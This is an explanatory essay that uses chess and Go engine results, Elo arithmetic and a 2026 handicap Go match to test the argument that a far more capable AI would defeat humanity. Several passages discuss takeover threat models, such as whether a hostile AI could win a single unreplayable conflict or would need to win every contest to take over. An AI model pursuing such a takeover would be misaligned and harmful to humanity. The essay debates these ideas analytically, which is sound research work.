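# What superhuman game-playing programs show about skill gaps and dominance

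## What games are supposed to show about skill and dominance

Superhuman game-playing programs play a particular game better than any human does. A chess program first won a match against the reigning world champion in 1997, and a Go program beat one of the strongest human players in 2016. Programs for poker and several video games have since played successfully against professionals. According to Windows on Theory, a computer-science blog, even the best humans cannot meaningfully compete at chess with software on an ordinary laptop.

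Writers on AI risk use these results as a small-scale model of a contest between humanity and an AI system far more capable than any human. Chess has been used this way the longest. *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, links this practice to the defeat of world champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's program Deep Blue, and notes that chess features prominently in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

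### The claim

The usual argument is that humanity would lose to a far more capable AI as an amateur loses to a chess champion, in a way nobody can predict. We can predict that the champion will win but not how, because anyone who could predict the champion's moves could play them too.

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an early version of the argument that an observer can predict the result of skilled play without predicting the moves. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and his best guess for either player's next move would be whatever looked best to him. But he can predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov. In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city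 he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, uses a thought experiment to resolve most of the apparent paradox of expecting a player to win without being able to predict its moves. Deep Blue has 20 legal moves in some position, and an observer who can't tell which it will choose gives each a probability of 5 per cent. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its move at random with those same probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes an odd move, he thinks it is probably a blunder, but if Deep Blue makes one, he thinks it is probably a good move that he overlooked. His belief about the result contains information that his beliefs about single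 moves do not, because he cannot work out in his head everything that follows from the rules of chess. The article adds that people may already know the best play in a very simple, closed game, as they do in noughts and crosses, and then nobody can play it at a surprising, superhuman level.

Later versions claim more. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answer the question *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* with Stockfish 17, a current chess program. Its moves are hard to predict and its victory over a human is easy to predict, and they continue: "So too with AIs". In an article for TIME in 2023, Yudkowsky expected "a total loss" for humanity against a hostile superhuman intelligence and offered as a fair metaphor a ten-year-old at the board against Stockfish 15. (Robert Miles, who makes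 videos about AI safety, has used a similar comparison, and the blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, replied by playing Stockfish with extra material.)

The opponent changes between these versions. Mr. G is a grandmaster, and the 2008 essay considers only how probable a Kasparov win is, as against a draw or a win for Mr. G. The ten-year-old has no chance worth mentioning. Evidence for the claim about Mr. G is not automatically evidence for the claim about the ten-year-old.

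### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument needs three premises:

1. A large enough gap in skill makes the result of a contest nearly certain.
2. AI will have such a gap over humans in the abilities that decide conflicts.
3. Real conflict resembles these games in the respects that matter.

Game results test the first premise directly, since anyone can count how often the stronger side wins at a given skill gap. They test the third less directly, through games that differ from standard chess in some of the ways real conflict does. Poker hides information, StarCraft runs in real time, Diplomacy has seven players who make and break alliances, and a chess player can start a game without a queen. How much skill still matters in games with these features is some evidence for or against the third premise.

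No quantity of games can establish the second premise, because a chess rating measures only skill at chess. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice facing a modern chess program. He cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but he knows it won't reach out and upset the board. Yudkowsky's prediction in the airport story that he will arrive similarly depends on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. Kasparov's results are excellent evidence that he is good at chess, but no evidence that he knows the city.

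The third premise has drawn the most direct attack. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, another article in Understanding AI, accepts that superhuman AI may well arrive but doubts that it would gain power over the world. It argues that chess players see the whole board, while generals and scientists work with large gaps in what they know. The rules of chess are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead, but in biology or war someone has to run the experiment and wait for the result. Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas a rogue AI would start far behind governments and large companies. Finally, the article argues that a person facing a chess program can get about an even chance by running another copy and playing the moves it recommends.

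The first two of these objections concern how far thought can replace experience, and chess alone cannot settle them. The third can be tested, because chess players have long given each other material handicaps. The fourth concerns who else will have skill, not how powerful skill is. On this objection, the relevant opponent is a human with the second-best AI.

A remark in Yudkowsky's own fiction supports the critics. In his story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a visiting International Master (the title below grandmaster) crushes a vain club player, Mr. Humman, who then proposes that they team up. The master declines. He is sure that Humman knows many things he doesn't, but not about chess, whose possibilities "are not as wide as the Earth", so one player can simply be better than another. A second character, Tessa, nevertheless applies the lesson to humans and superintelligence. Whether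 the comparison holds depends on the third premise, which concerns how much the wider world leaves for the weaker side to use.

### How the programs play

An engine is a program that plays a board game, such as Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero for chess and KataGo for Go. The basic design combines a search with an evaluation, and Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, finds it already in a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The search plays out possible continuations, and the evaluation scores each resulting position by how good it looks. The classic way to combine them, used by Deep Blue, is minimax, which assumes that each side will pick what is best for itself. Suppose move A allows two replies, leading to positions worth +3 and −5 to the engine, and move B allows replies leading to +1 and 0. The opponent would choose the reply worth −5 after A and the reply worth 0 after B, so the engine plays B.

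Minimax did poorly at Go. In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations instead of trying them all. It made programs much stronger, but not strong enough to beat champions. The company DeepMind then combined it with neural networks, which are large formulas whose numbers a computer adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. In DeepMind's program AlphaGo, the networks propose promising moves and estimate who is winning. The search looks first at the proposed moves, averages the estimates it collects along each line, and explores further the lines whose averages stay high. The number of positions examined before a move is the number of search visits. More visits mean stronger play, so the same network can be a weaker or a stronger opponent depending on how long the search runs.

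Self-play is training in which a program learns from games against copies of itself. Whatever works becomes more likely, and the slightly better program then plays itself again. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an account by DeepMind's David Silver of how this went for AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. Over 40 days of training, the program arrived at the corner openings that human players had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top professionals now study. Human skill did not limit how well the program could play, but a program trained this way learns only from positions that arise in its own games, and a human opponent may steer for different ones.

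After training, developers normally release a frozen program, one that no longer learns, so an opponent can exploit the same weakness repeatedly. *As if chess moves could ever have* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky's story, argues that a person could in principle even memorise a line that beats a given engine, provided someone had found such a line and the engine never varied its moves. Deliberate randomness would prevent this, and so would accidental variation in the computer's speed. An engine able to draw against perfect play would also be safe from this, but the author doubts that present engines are anywhere near that good.

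Human professionals do something similar when they study an opponent's favourite openings. This is exploitative play, which takes advantage of the mistakes of a particular kind of opponent but leaves the player open to counter-play. Equilibrium play is instead chosen to be safe against the best possible opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0, and the expected score is the average. A player who picks each sign at random with probability 1/3 has an expected score of exactly 1/2 against anybody, and so can neither exploit an opponent nor be exploited. If an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two signs a quarter each, a player who always picks paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an expected score of 0.625. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the paper player's score drops to 0.

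### Milestones

The first two entries come from the chronology in *Chess and Informatics*, the Go results from Plaat, and the poker and StarCraft entries from Dharna and colleagues.

- 1978: David Levy, an International Master, beat the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5–1.5 and so won a ten-year-old bet that no computer would defeat him by then. The program did take one game, the first that any computer won against a master.
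- 1997: Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5.
- 2016: AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul, in a match that ended on 15 March. In 2017 it also beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie.
- 2017: Libratus beat champion players at two-player poker, and Pluribus later beat professionals at a table of six.
- 2019: AlphaStar challenged top players at StarCraft II.
- 2022: Cicero, a program from Meta, played Diplomacy successfully against humans, with negotiation in ordinary language.

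AlphaGo's match supports only half of the claim that observers can predict the winner but not the moves. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, though players learn from childhood to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. Silver recalls that Go players suspected an operator error. But experts had not predicted the winner either. Plaat writes that specialists had expected play at that level to be at least ten years away. "Anyone can say that he will win" is true of a champion with a record, but it was not true of AlphaGo before this match.

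### Three senses of dominance

Statistical dominance is an advantage that shows reliably only over many games. In Yudkowsky's story, Tessa works out that a player would need a rating of 2330 to have 40–60 odds against a master rated 2400. If the master wins each game with probability 0.6 and there are no draws, he comes out ahead about 75 per cent of the time over 11 games and about 98 per cent of the time over 101. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* remarks that with equal forces even a small difference in intelligence can be decisive. This can be true over a long match, but a small difference gives only a small edge in a single game.

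Decisive dominance is an advantage so large that the stronger player is almost certain to win any single game. Tessa has this in mind when she says she would bet on the master to beat Humman "as close to every time as makes no difference". Decisive dominance doesn't require perfect play. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* discusses Stockfish's trouble with fortresses, positions in which the side with less material has an unbreakable defence. But few humans last long enough against Stockfish to build one.

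The famous matches are weaker evidence of dominance than their fame suggests. Deep Blue finished one point ahead over six games, which could easily happen between equals. If AlphaGo and Lee Sedol had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had a 6/32 chance, or about 19 per cent, of winning at least four of their five games. The case for decisive dominance rests on programs' later results, though even then a superior program can lose. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reports that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, lost 24 (2 per cent) of its 1,200 games against Stockfish, 5 as White and 19 as Black. The rest were not necessarily wins, because chess games can be drawn.

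A third kind of dominance is winning a single conflict that cannot be replayed. In the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky stresses that if humanity gets superhuman AI wrong on the first try, it will not be around to learn from the mistake. Most of what humans do against stronger players, such as studying their past games or probing a version of a program that no longer changes until they find a weakness, takes more than one game. In a first conflict, people also have no earlier ones to judge from, so they may learn how large the skill gap was only from the result.

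The lack of a replay is a risk for the stronger side too. Chess 4.7 was clearly weaker than Levy but still won a game, and it would have won the match if that had been the only game. An AI that was only likely to win would take a real risk by starting a conflict it could not survive losing. But humanity needs more than a fair chance of survival to feel safe, and Tessa doubts that a superintelligence would have to win every contest with every human to take over.

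How much an edge in skill matters in a single conflict depends on how the conflict is structured. If the stronger side has a 60 per cent chance of winning each of a hundred separate, equally important engagements, it will almost certainly win most of them, as a master does in a long match. But if the first engagement settles the rest, the weaker side still has a 40 per cent chance of winning the whole conflict.

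## How a rating gap becomes a win probability

Chess players measure differences in skill with the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted it in 1970. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, or average points per game. The usual formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. When d is 0, the power of ten equals 1 and the expected score is 1/2. Every 400 rating points of advantage multiply the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. Only the difference in ratings matters, so a player rated 1200 has the same expected score against one rated 1000 as a player rated 2800 has against one rated 2600.

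| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 36% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 24% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 9% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 1% | 100 to 1 |

A game changes a rating in proportion to how far the result departs from the forecast:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K is the most points a player's rating can change in one game. FIDE's rating regulations (2023) set K at 40 for new players, 20 for most others and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. Suppose a player rated 1700 meets one rated 1500, both with K = 20. The favourite's expected score is 0.76, so they gain 20 × (1 − 0.76) = 4.8 points for a win, and lose 5.2 for a draw and 15.2 for a loss. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. If the favourite keeps scoring 76 per cent against such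 opponents, their gains and losses cancel out.

A performance rating is calculated in the opposite direction, from results to a rating. It is the rating at which a player's actual score against given opponents would be the expected score. FIDE takes the opponents' average rating and adds a number from a table of percentage scores. A player who scores 7.5 out of 10 against opponents averaging 1800 gets 193 extra points, for a performance rating of 1993. This method fails for a perfect score, because no finite rating makes 100 per cent the expected result, so FIDE's table uses a notional 800 points. If a program wins every game against humans, we can therefore tell from those games that it is far stronger than they are, but not how much stronger.

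### Expected score and the chance of winning

A player with an expected score of 75 per cent might win 75 games in 100 and lose 25, or win 50, draw 50 and lose none. Both records correspond to the same rating advantage. But in a conflict that a side can't survive losing, the first record would mean a 25 per cent risk of destruction and the second would mean no risk.

To get from an expected score to a chance of winning, we also need the chance of a draw. The chance of winning is the expected score minus half the chance of a draw. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, estimated draw rates from a database of about 2.1 million games, using players rated at least 2000. Equally rated players drew between 35 and 55 per cent of their games, more often at higher ratings, and draws became rarer as the gap widened. For a 2600-rated player with the white pieces and an opponent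 191 points lower, Berg's model gives a draw chance of about 33 per cent. The expected score of 75 per cent then consists of roughly 58.5 per cent wins, 33 per cent draws and 8.5 per cent losses. (This ignores the advantage of moving first, which Berg puts at about 35 rating points.)

### Logistic and normal curves

The formula above describes a logistic curve, which FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) also uses. Elo himself started from a normal (bell-shaped) curve. In his model, a player's performance varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 200 points, and the player who performs better wins. The difference between two players' performances has a standard deviation of about 283 points (200 times the square root of 2), and the favourite's expected score is the probability that the favourite performs better.

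FIDE's official tables still follow the normal curve closely. They give the stronger player an expected score of 95 per cent at a gap of 470 points, while the logistic formula gives that score at about 512. The two curves never differ by more than about one and a half percentage points, so the choice between them hardly matters over most of the range. But at a gap of 800 points, the weaker player's expected score is about 1 per cent on the logistic curve and about 0.23 per cent on the normal one, a factor of four. That difference matters when estimating how close to certain a win is at a very large gap, and few people have played enough games at such gaps to settle which curve is more accurate there.

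### What happens in real tournaments

The statistician Jeff Sonas has repeatedly checked the forecasts against FIDE's records. In *The Elo rating system* (2011), he analysed 1.54 million games played between October 2007 and August 2010. Favourites with a lead of 240 points scored 76 per cent instead of the 80 forecast by FIDE's table, and those with a lead of exactly 400 scored 88 per cent instead of 92. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024), he reported a larger shortfall. Over the preceding five years, favourites with a 200-point lead had scored 68 per cent, against a forecast of 76. Players rated near 1000 had scored 19 per cent against players near 1400, more than double the 8 per cent in the table and equivalent to a performance rating of 1144.

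Among humans, at least, lower-rated players score more than predicted. Sonas's explanation is that the ratings exaggerate the differences between players, so a 200-point gap on the list stands for a smaller gap in strength than the formula assumes. The higher scores therefore don't show that weakness is less of a handicap than people think. In the 2011 data, he got a good fit by multiplying every rating gap by 5/6. If luck guaranteed the weaker player a minimum share of the points, this rescaling wouldn't work, because the favourites' scores would level off below 100 per cent. Instead they kept climbing, to between 98 and 100 per cent for leads of 700 to 900 points.

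Sonas attributes the stretching mainly to the many new players, often children, whose first ratings were below their real strength. They then took points from established players, who became underrated in turn. FIDE accepted his remedy and on 1 March 2024 raised every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000, so 1000 became 1400 and 1500 became 1700. In his simulations, this removed about two-thirds of the discrepancy.

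Games between engines are also evidence against a general rule that underdogs beat the forecast. Berg found that human underdogs rated above 2000 did slightly better than forecast, and at a gap of 417 points the difference was enough to cancel the advantage of the white pieces. But in nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900, the favourites did better than the formula predicts. Faster play may help the weaker human a little. Sonas reports that favourites with a 500-point lead scored about 85 per cent in standard games, 83 per cent in rapid and 82 per cent in blitz, which he attributes to the chaos of fast chess.

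Under FIDE's 400-point rule, a rating difference of more than 400 points counts as 400, which caps the favourite's expected score at 92 per cent. A grandmaster with K = 10 therefore gains at least 0.8 points for any win, however weak the opponent. In 2022 FIDE limited players to one use of the cap per tournament, and in March 2024 it removed that limit. *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the highest-rated players in the world, gained nine points by winning 11 games against players rated no higher than 2250. On 1 October FIDE withdrew the cap for players rated 2650 or above. *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) reports that Nakamura soon afterwards scored 5.5 out of 6 in a Canadian tournament but lost 3.4 rating points.

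Neither version of the rule matches what elite players score against much weaker opponents. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes Sonas, who counted 199 games between January 2022 and April 2023 in which a player rated 2600 to 2799 faced someone rated below 2000. The favourites took 192 points, or 96.5 per cent. The capped forecast of 92 per cent is too low, and the uncapped forecast, which reaches 100 per cent at a gap of 750 points, is too high. These games are about as close as the official records come to a test of decisive dominance between humans, and the much weaker side still took seven points. Some of the opponents may have been underrated juniors, so the true gaps in skill were perhaps smaller than the rating gaps.

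### One chance in 1.3 million

In the odds experiment mentioned earlier, titotal put his own strength at about 1100 and that of the engine Stockfish 14 at 3549, and estimated his chance of winning an even game at 1 in 1.3 million. The arithmetic is simple. The gap is 2449 points, and 2449/400 is about 6.12. Ten to the power of 6.12 is roughly 1.3 million, so the formula gives the engine about 1.3 million points for every one of his. (Strictly this is an expected score, so two draws would do as well as one win.)

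Nobody has observed a frequency like this. At ten minutes a game, 1.3 million games would take 25 years of nonstop play and yield about one point on average, far too little to confirm the estimate. The number comes from a chain of comparisons between players much closer in strength. Amateurs play slightly stronger amateurs, who play club players, who play masters, while engines get their ratings mostly from games against other engines. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) works through the case in which only such a chain connects the players, and the rating difference between the two ends is the sum of the differences along the links. An error that repeats in every link therefore adds up along the chain. The sum also assumes that strength lies on a single scale, so that beating the players who beat someone counts as much as beating that person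 directly.

Small changes in the assumptions move the answer enormously:

- FIDE's correction of March 2024 would turn a rating of 1100 into 1460. The gap to the engine shrinks to 2089 points and the chance rises to about 1 in 167,000, though neither player has become any better or worse.
- Elo's normal curve, applied to the original gap, gives about 1 in 400 quadrillion. This is some 300 billion times less likely than the logistic estimate, from a curve that fits ordinary tournament games about as well.

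With a rating gap this large, accidents also affect the amateur's expected score more than his play does. If in one game out of 100,000 the program crashed and forfeited, or somebody recorded the result backwards, the amateur would get about thirteen times as many points from these accidents as the formula predicts from his play. titotal thinks his real chance is probably much lower than the estimate, and about equal to the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code. Against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, his estimated chance is 1 in 24,000, but he thinks his real chance would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk.

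The amateur's position in an even game is still hopeless, but the formula is a poor guide to how hopeless. There is little evidence to test it at gaps above 800 or 900 points, so a figure such as 1 in 1.3 million isn't a measured risk.

### Ranks in Go

Go players traditionally use ranks. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and move down to 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan, and amateur ranks then go up to 7 dan. One amateur rank corresponds to about one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places before the game begins. If a 3 dan gives a 1 dan two stones, each should win about half the time. Professionals have separate grades from 1 to 9 dan, which are much closer together in strength.

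The European Go Federation (EGF) converts these ranks into ratings. On its scale, an amateur 1 dan has 2100 points and each amateur rank is worth 100. A professional 1 dan starts at 2700, level with an amateur 7 dan, and each further professional grade adds only 30 points, so a professional 9 dan has 2940. The professional values are provisional. The website Go Ratings instead estimates professionals' strength directly from their results, and revises its estimates of their past strength as new results arrive.

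The EGF's formula is a logistic curve like the one in chess. It replaces the fixed 400 with a number that shrinks as the players get stronger, so the same gap in rank produces more lopsided results near the top. The table shows the formula's output, with the one-rank gap also converted into chess Elo points.

| Weaker player's level | Stronger player wins, one rank apart | Stronger player wins, three ranks apart | One rank in chess Elo |
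|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 62% | 82% | 87 |
| Amateur 1 dan | 73% | 95% | 174 |
| Amateur 7 dan | 81% | 99% | 248 |

The EGF has since replaced this formula. Ratings had been drifting downwards, much as in chess, according to an April 2021 notice that jlt and gennan discuss on a Go forum in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*. The new calculation raised players around 1 dan by a little less than one rank and left most stronger dan players almost unchanged.

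The EGF attributes the pattern to stronger players being more consistent. A difference of one rank is worth a head start of roughly one move, in a game that lasts about 240 moves. Beginners each waste many times that much during a game, so the head start has little effect on who wins. Strong players waste much less and are better at turning a small lead into a win, so the same head start decides many more of their games.

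## How far the best programs are above the best humans

The best chess engines are rated roughly 800 points above the highest rating any human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. The Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 99 per cent at a gap of that size, so Carlsen at his peak could expect about one point from a hundred games, say from two draws. But the two ratings come from separate pools, because humans earn their ratings against other humans and engines against other engines. Only a small number of old or informal games connect the two.

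### Where engine ratings get their level

The Elo formula uses only rating differences, so games among engines can't establish how their ratings compare with human ratings. Whoever keeps a list has to set its overall level another way. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which keeps one of the oldest lists, used some 300 games that computers played against Swedish tournament players around 1990. In 2000 it lowered every rating by 100 points because the level looked too high. The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), an often-quoted volunteer project, also rates engines on their games against each other, so its level is a convention too.

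An error in the rating level can change the human's expected score by a large factor while hardly changing the engine's. If the true gap is 600 points, the human can expect 3 points from a hundred games. If it is 1,000 points, the human can expect one point from about three hundred. The gap also depends on the choice of engine. titotal's figure of 3549 for Stockfish 14 is only 667 points above Carlsen's record, which would give him an expected score of about 2 per cent.

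### The last level matches in chess

The last serious matches on level terms took place two decades ago. In 2005 the program Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5.5–0.5. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4–2. After that there was little doubt about who would win, and organisers who still wanted a contest usually had the program start with less material.

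Together, the two programs scored 9.5 out of 12, which implies a lead of about 230 rating points over their opponents. Most of the present 800-point gap therefore comes from newer engines beating older ones. The newer engines are clearly much stronger, but the exact size of the gap depends on assuming that a rating point won from another engine is worth as much against a human.

A later match had more games but was much less formal. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* describes 44 games between Tang, a grandmaster known for his speed, and an early version of Leela running on an ordinary graphics card. Tang won one game and drew six, for 4 points out of 44. Leela scored the other 40, a ten-to-one ratio that corresponds to a gap of 400 rating points.

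That figure mostly measures very fast chess. Tang lost all six of the slower games, which started with 15 or 5 minutes on the clock. He drew three of the eight one-minute games by building fortresses, and scored his other 2.5 points in a final phase of 30 games, most of them with 15 seconds a side. In the game he won, Leela lost its queen to a simple tactic after thinking for less than a tenth of a second. The organisers estimated that Leela would have avoided the blunder with a quarter of a second. With more time for both sides, the gap was probably well over 400 points, even for an early Leela on modest hardware.

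### From ratings to handicap stones in Go

Go has the same measuring problem. In 2017 DeepMind published a rating of 5185 for AlphaGo Zero and 3739 for the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. A gap of 1,446 points implies that the older version would win about one game in 4,100. The two programs played 100 games and AlphaGo Zero won them all. A player only 600 points stronger would also have about a 5 per cent chance of winning 100 games in a row, so the match shows that the gap is very large but can't establish that it is 1,446 points. DeepMind included AlphaGo's games against human professionals in the calculation because ratings based on self-play alone came out unrealistically high.

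Handicap stones are a better way to compare programs with humans than an unbroken run of wins, which can't show how large the gap is. A handicap can bring the two sides close to an even score, and its size then measures the gap.

A two-stone handicap is smaller than it sounds. In an even game, Black moves first and White receives extra points, called komi, to compensate. According to Lantz, in *go lives*, players now consider about 7.5 points fair. With two handicap stones, Black in effect plays a move, White passes, and Black plays again. So Black gets one extra move, and White gets only half a point of komi to compensate for Black moving first.

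### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

Before 2026, estimates of the handicap a top professional needs varied widely. An old saying among Go players put it at about three stones against God. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) mentions analysts who thought a professional might need as many as six against the best programs. KataGo already had an overwhelming record against professionals who took two stones, and it had often won at three or four, according to the Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*.

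At a press conference on 14 July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, said that before the organisers approached him, he had never won a practice game against strong programs with a two-stone handicap and had never lost one with three stones (류, 2026, *인공지능 잡으러 신공지능이 간다…신진서 “2승 이상 거두고 싶다*). He then practised against programs of about KataGo's strength. He put his chances of winning below 10 per cent if a game turned into a fight, and at 60 to 70 per cent or more if it stayed quiet until the endgame.

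The match marked ten years since AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. It took place at a television studio in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026, and Shin received a two-stone handicap in every game. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*, Shin had five hours plus a single 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and ran on four RTX 3090s, a consumer graphics card. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. In 20 seconds the program could reportedly weigh 26,000 variations (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*).

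Shin won the match 2–1. He started each game with an advantage of about 18.5 points, and the last column of the table shows how much of it KataGo took back.

| Game | Moves | Result | Points KataGo gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned, about 28.8 points behind | 47 |
| 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 7 |

In the first game, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of Shin's corner stones. Shin said the move may have lost the program about a point but made a month of his preparation useless (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Shin kept the lead into the middle game. Then, during a fight along the lower side, he tried to split two of White's groups on his 103rd move. The estimated win probability favored KataGo for the first time, and soon afterwards the program captured five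 of his stones.

The second game began with a standard corner sequence of more than 50 moves, which Shin played without error. It settled about a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to create complications. Later, against his own plan, he cut off a large white group in the centre and won the fight. At one point his estimated win probability fell to 89 per cent, and he said afterwards that he had thought he was losing. In the third game he changed the opening deliberately, although he knew a reply that usually led to positions he did well in. He then built a large territory, avoided major fights and was never in serious danger. (The Korea Times puts his lowest win probability in that game at 95 per cent and Kyunghyang Shinmun puts it at 99.)

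These percentages assume strong play by both sides from the current position on. A human who has to hold the lead against KataGo for another hundred moves has a much lower chance of winning. The estimate was already 99 per cent in Shin's favour before the first move of each game, yet many Go experts thought even a single win would be a success for him.

### How large a gap the match implies

If two stones had given Shin an even chance in each game, he would have had a 50 per cent chance of winning at least two of the three. With a 20 per cent chance per game, that chance would still have been about 10 per cent. A player with a 90 per cent chance per game would lose at least one game in 27 per cent of such matches. The result is good evidence that he doesn't need six stones, but weak evidence about whether he needs one and a half, two or three.

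Under the EGF's older formula, one rank near the top of the amateur scale was worth about 250 chess Elo points. At that rate, a true 20 per cent chance of winning would mean, roughly, that Shin needs one more stone for an even match, and a true 90 per cent chance would mean that he needs about one and a half fewer. His practice record narrows this range somewhat, because he had never lost with three stones. Two to three stones is therefore a sensible estimate for the best human under these conditions, though Shin didn't say how many practice games he had played. He told reporters that he still couldn't say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

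The match conditions favored Shin in two ways. He had five hours, while KataGo, at 20 seconds a move, used at most about 50 minutes in any game, and it would have played more strongly with more time or better hardware. He had also prepared for weeks against similar programs, while a frozen program can't prepare for him. But he didn't win through the kind of blind spot that has let much weaker players beat KataGo. Such a win would have been little evidence about the general gap.

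KataGo's style may also make the gap look smaller than it is. Shin remarked that the program doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. A strong human who gives two stones often plays moves that are objectively a little worse but likely to confuse the opponent. This exploitative play makes sense for a player who starts 18 points behind and has to wait for mistakes. A program trained specifically to catch up against humans might be able to give Shin more than two stones. We don't know how many more, because nobody has reported such a match.

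Even so, two or three stones is a surprisingly small gap for a program that top professionals don't expect to beat in an even game. In the third game, Shin gave back only 7 of his 18.5 points over his roughly 110 moves, or about one-sixteenth of a point per move. At the same rate, he would have lost an even game of that length by 7 points. The calculation is crude, since a player who is ahead will give up a few points for safety and one who is behind has to take risks. But it shows how a program that is only slightly better on each move can win nearly every game, if its advantage is consistent enough and the game is long. Shin also said that he couldn't expect to win an even game by defending a lead and would have to return to his usual fighting style to create chances.

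Both the gap in even games and the handicap needed to close it matter for the argument about AI and conflict. KataGo's advantage over humans looks like decisive dominance in even games, but one extra move and a few points of compensation can roughly cancel it. Someone told only that programs are rated thousands of points above amateurs, or that nobody can beat them, would probably guess that the best human needs far more help than that.

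### How long programs took to pass humans

Programs took about half a century to get from beginner to champion in chess and more than thirty years in Go, according to the research group AI Impacts. In chess, 19 years passed between a program's first win against a master and Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. The best humans stayed competitive for several years after that, and in 2006 a world champion could still play a respectable match without a handicap.

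The best human and the best program could compete seriously for around a decade in chess, but for perhaps only a year or two in Go. Before AlphaGo, Go programs were much weaker than the best professionals. Lee Sedol won one game against AlphaGo in 2016, Ke Jie lost all three of his a year later, and humans have had little chance of beating the best programs without a handicap since.

Those figures describe how long researchers needed to find methods that worked. A single program can cross the same range much faster once the methods exist. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and, within three days of training, overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. The decades are the right basis for predicting how much warning humans would get before an AI overtakes them if progress depends on new ideas, but the days are if someone already has the ideas and only has to run the computers.

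### Whether humans have improved

Ratings can't easily show whether professionals have improved since AlphaGo. If every player gets better by the same amount, their results against each other stay the same, and so do their ratings. We need an outside measure, such as an engine's evaluation of their moves or their results in handicap matches against a program.

Strong players think humans have improved. Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional who commented on Shin's match, thought that without ten years of learning from AI, winning even with three stones would have been difficult. Shin believes that humans have definitely improved in the opening. His progress from no wins with two stones to two wins out of three also suggests improvement, although some of it surely came from preparing for one particular opponent.

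In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used KataGo to estimate who would end up owning each point on the board, then added a stone at random and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. Repeating this gave them a network of connections for each position. They call the network's overall strength "strategic tension", and it is high when a move in one area can affect many others. Tension in professional games was roughly flat until 2007, rose faster after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, so AlphaGo can't have started it, but the peak coincides with the years when professionals began training with much stronger programs.

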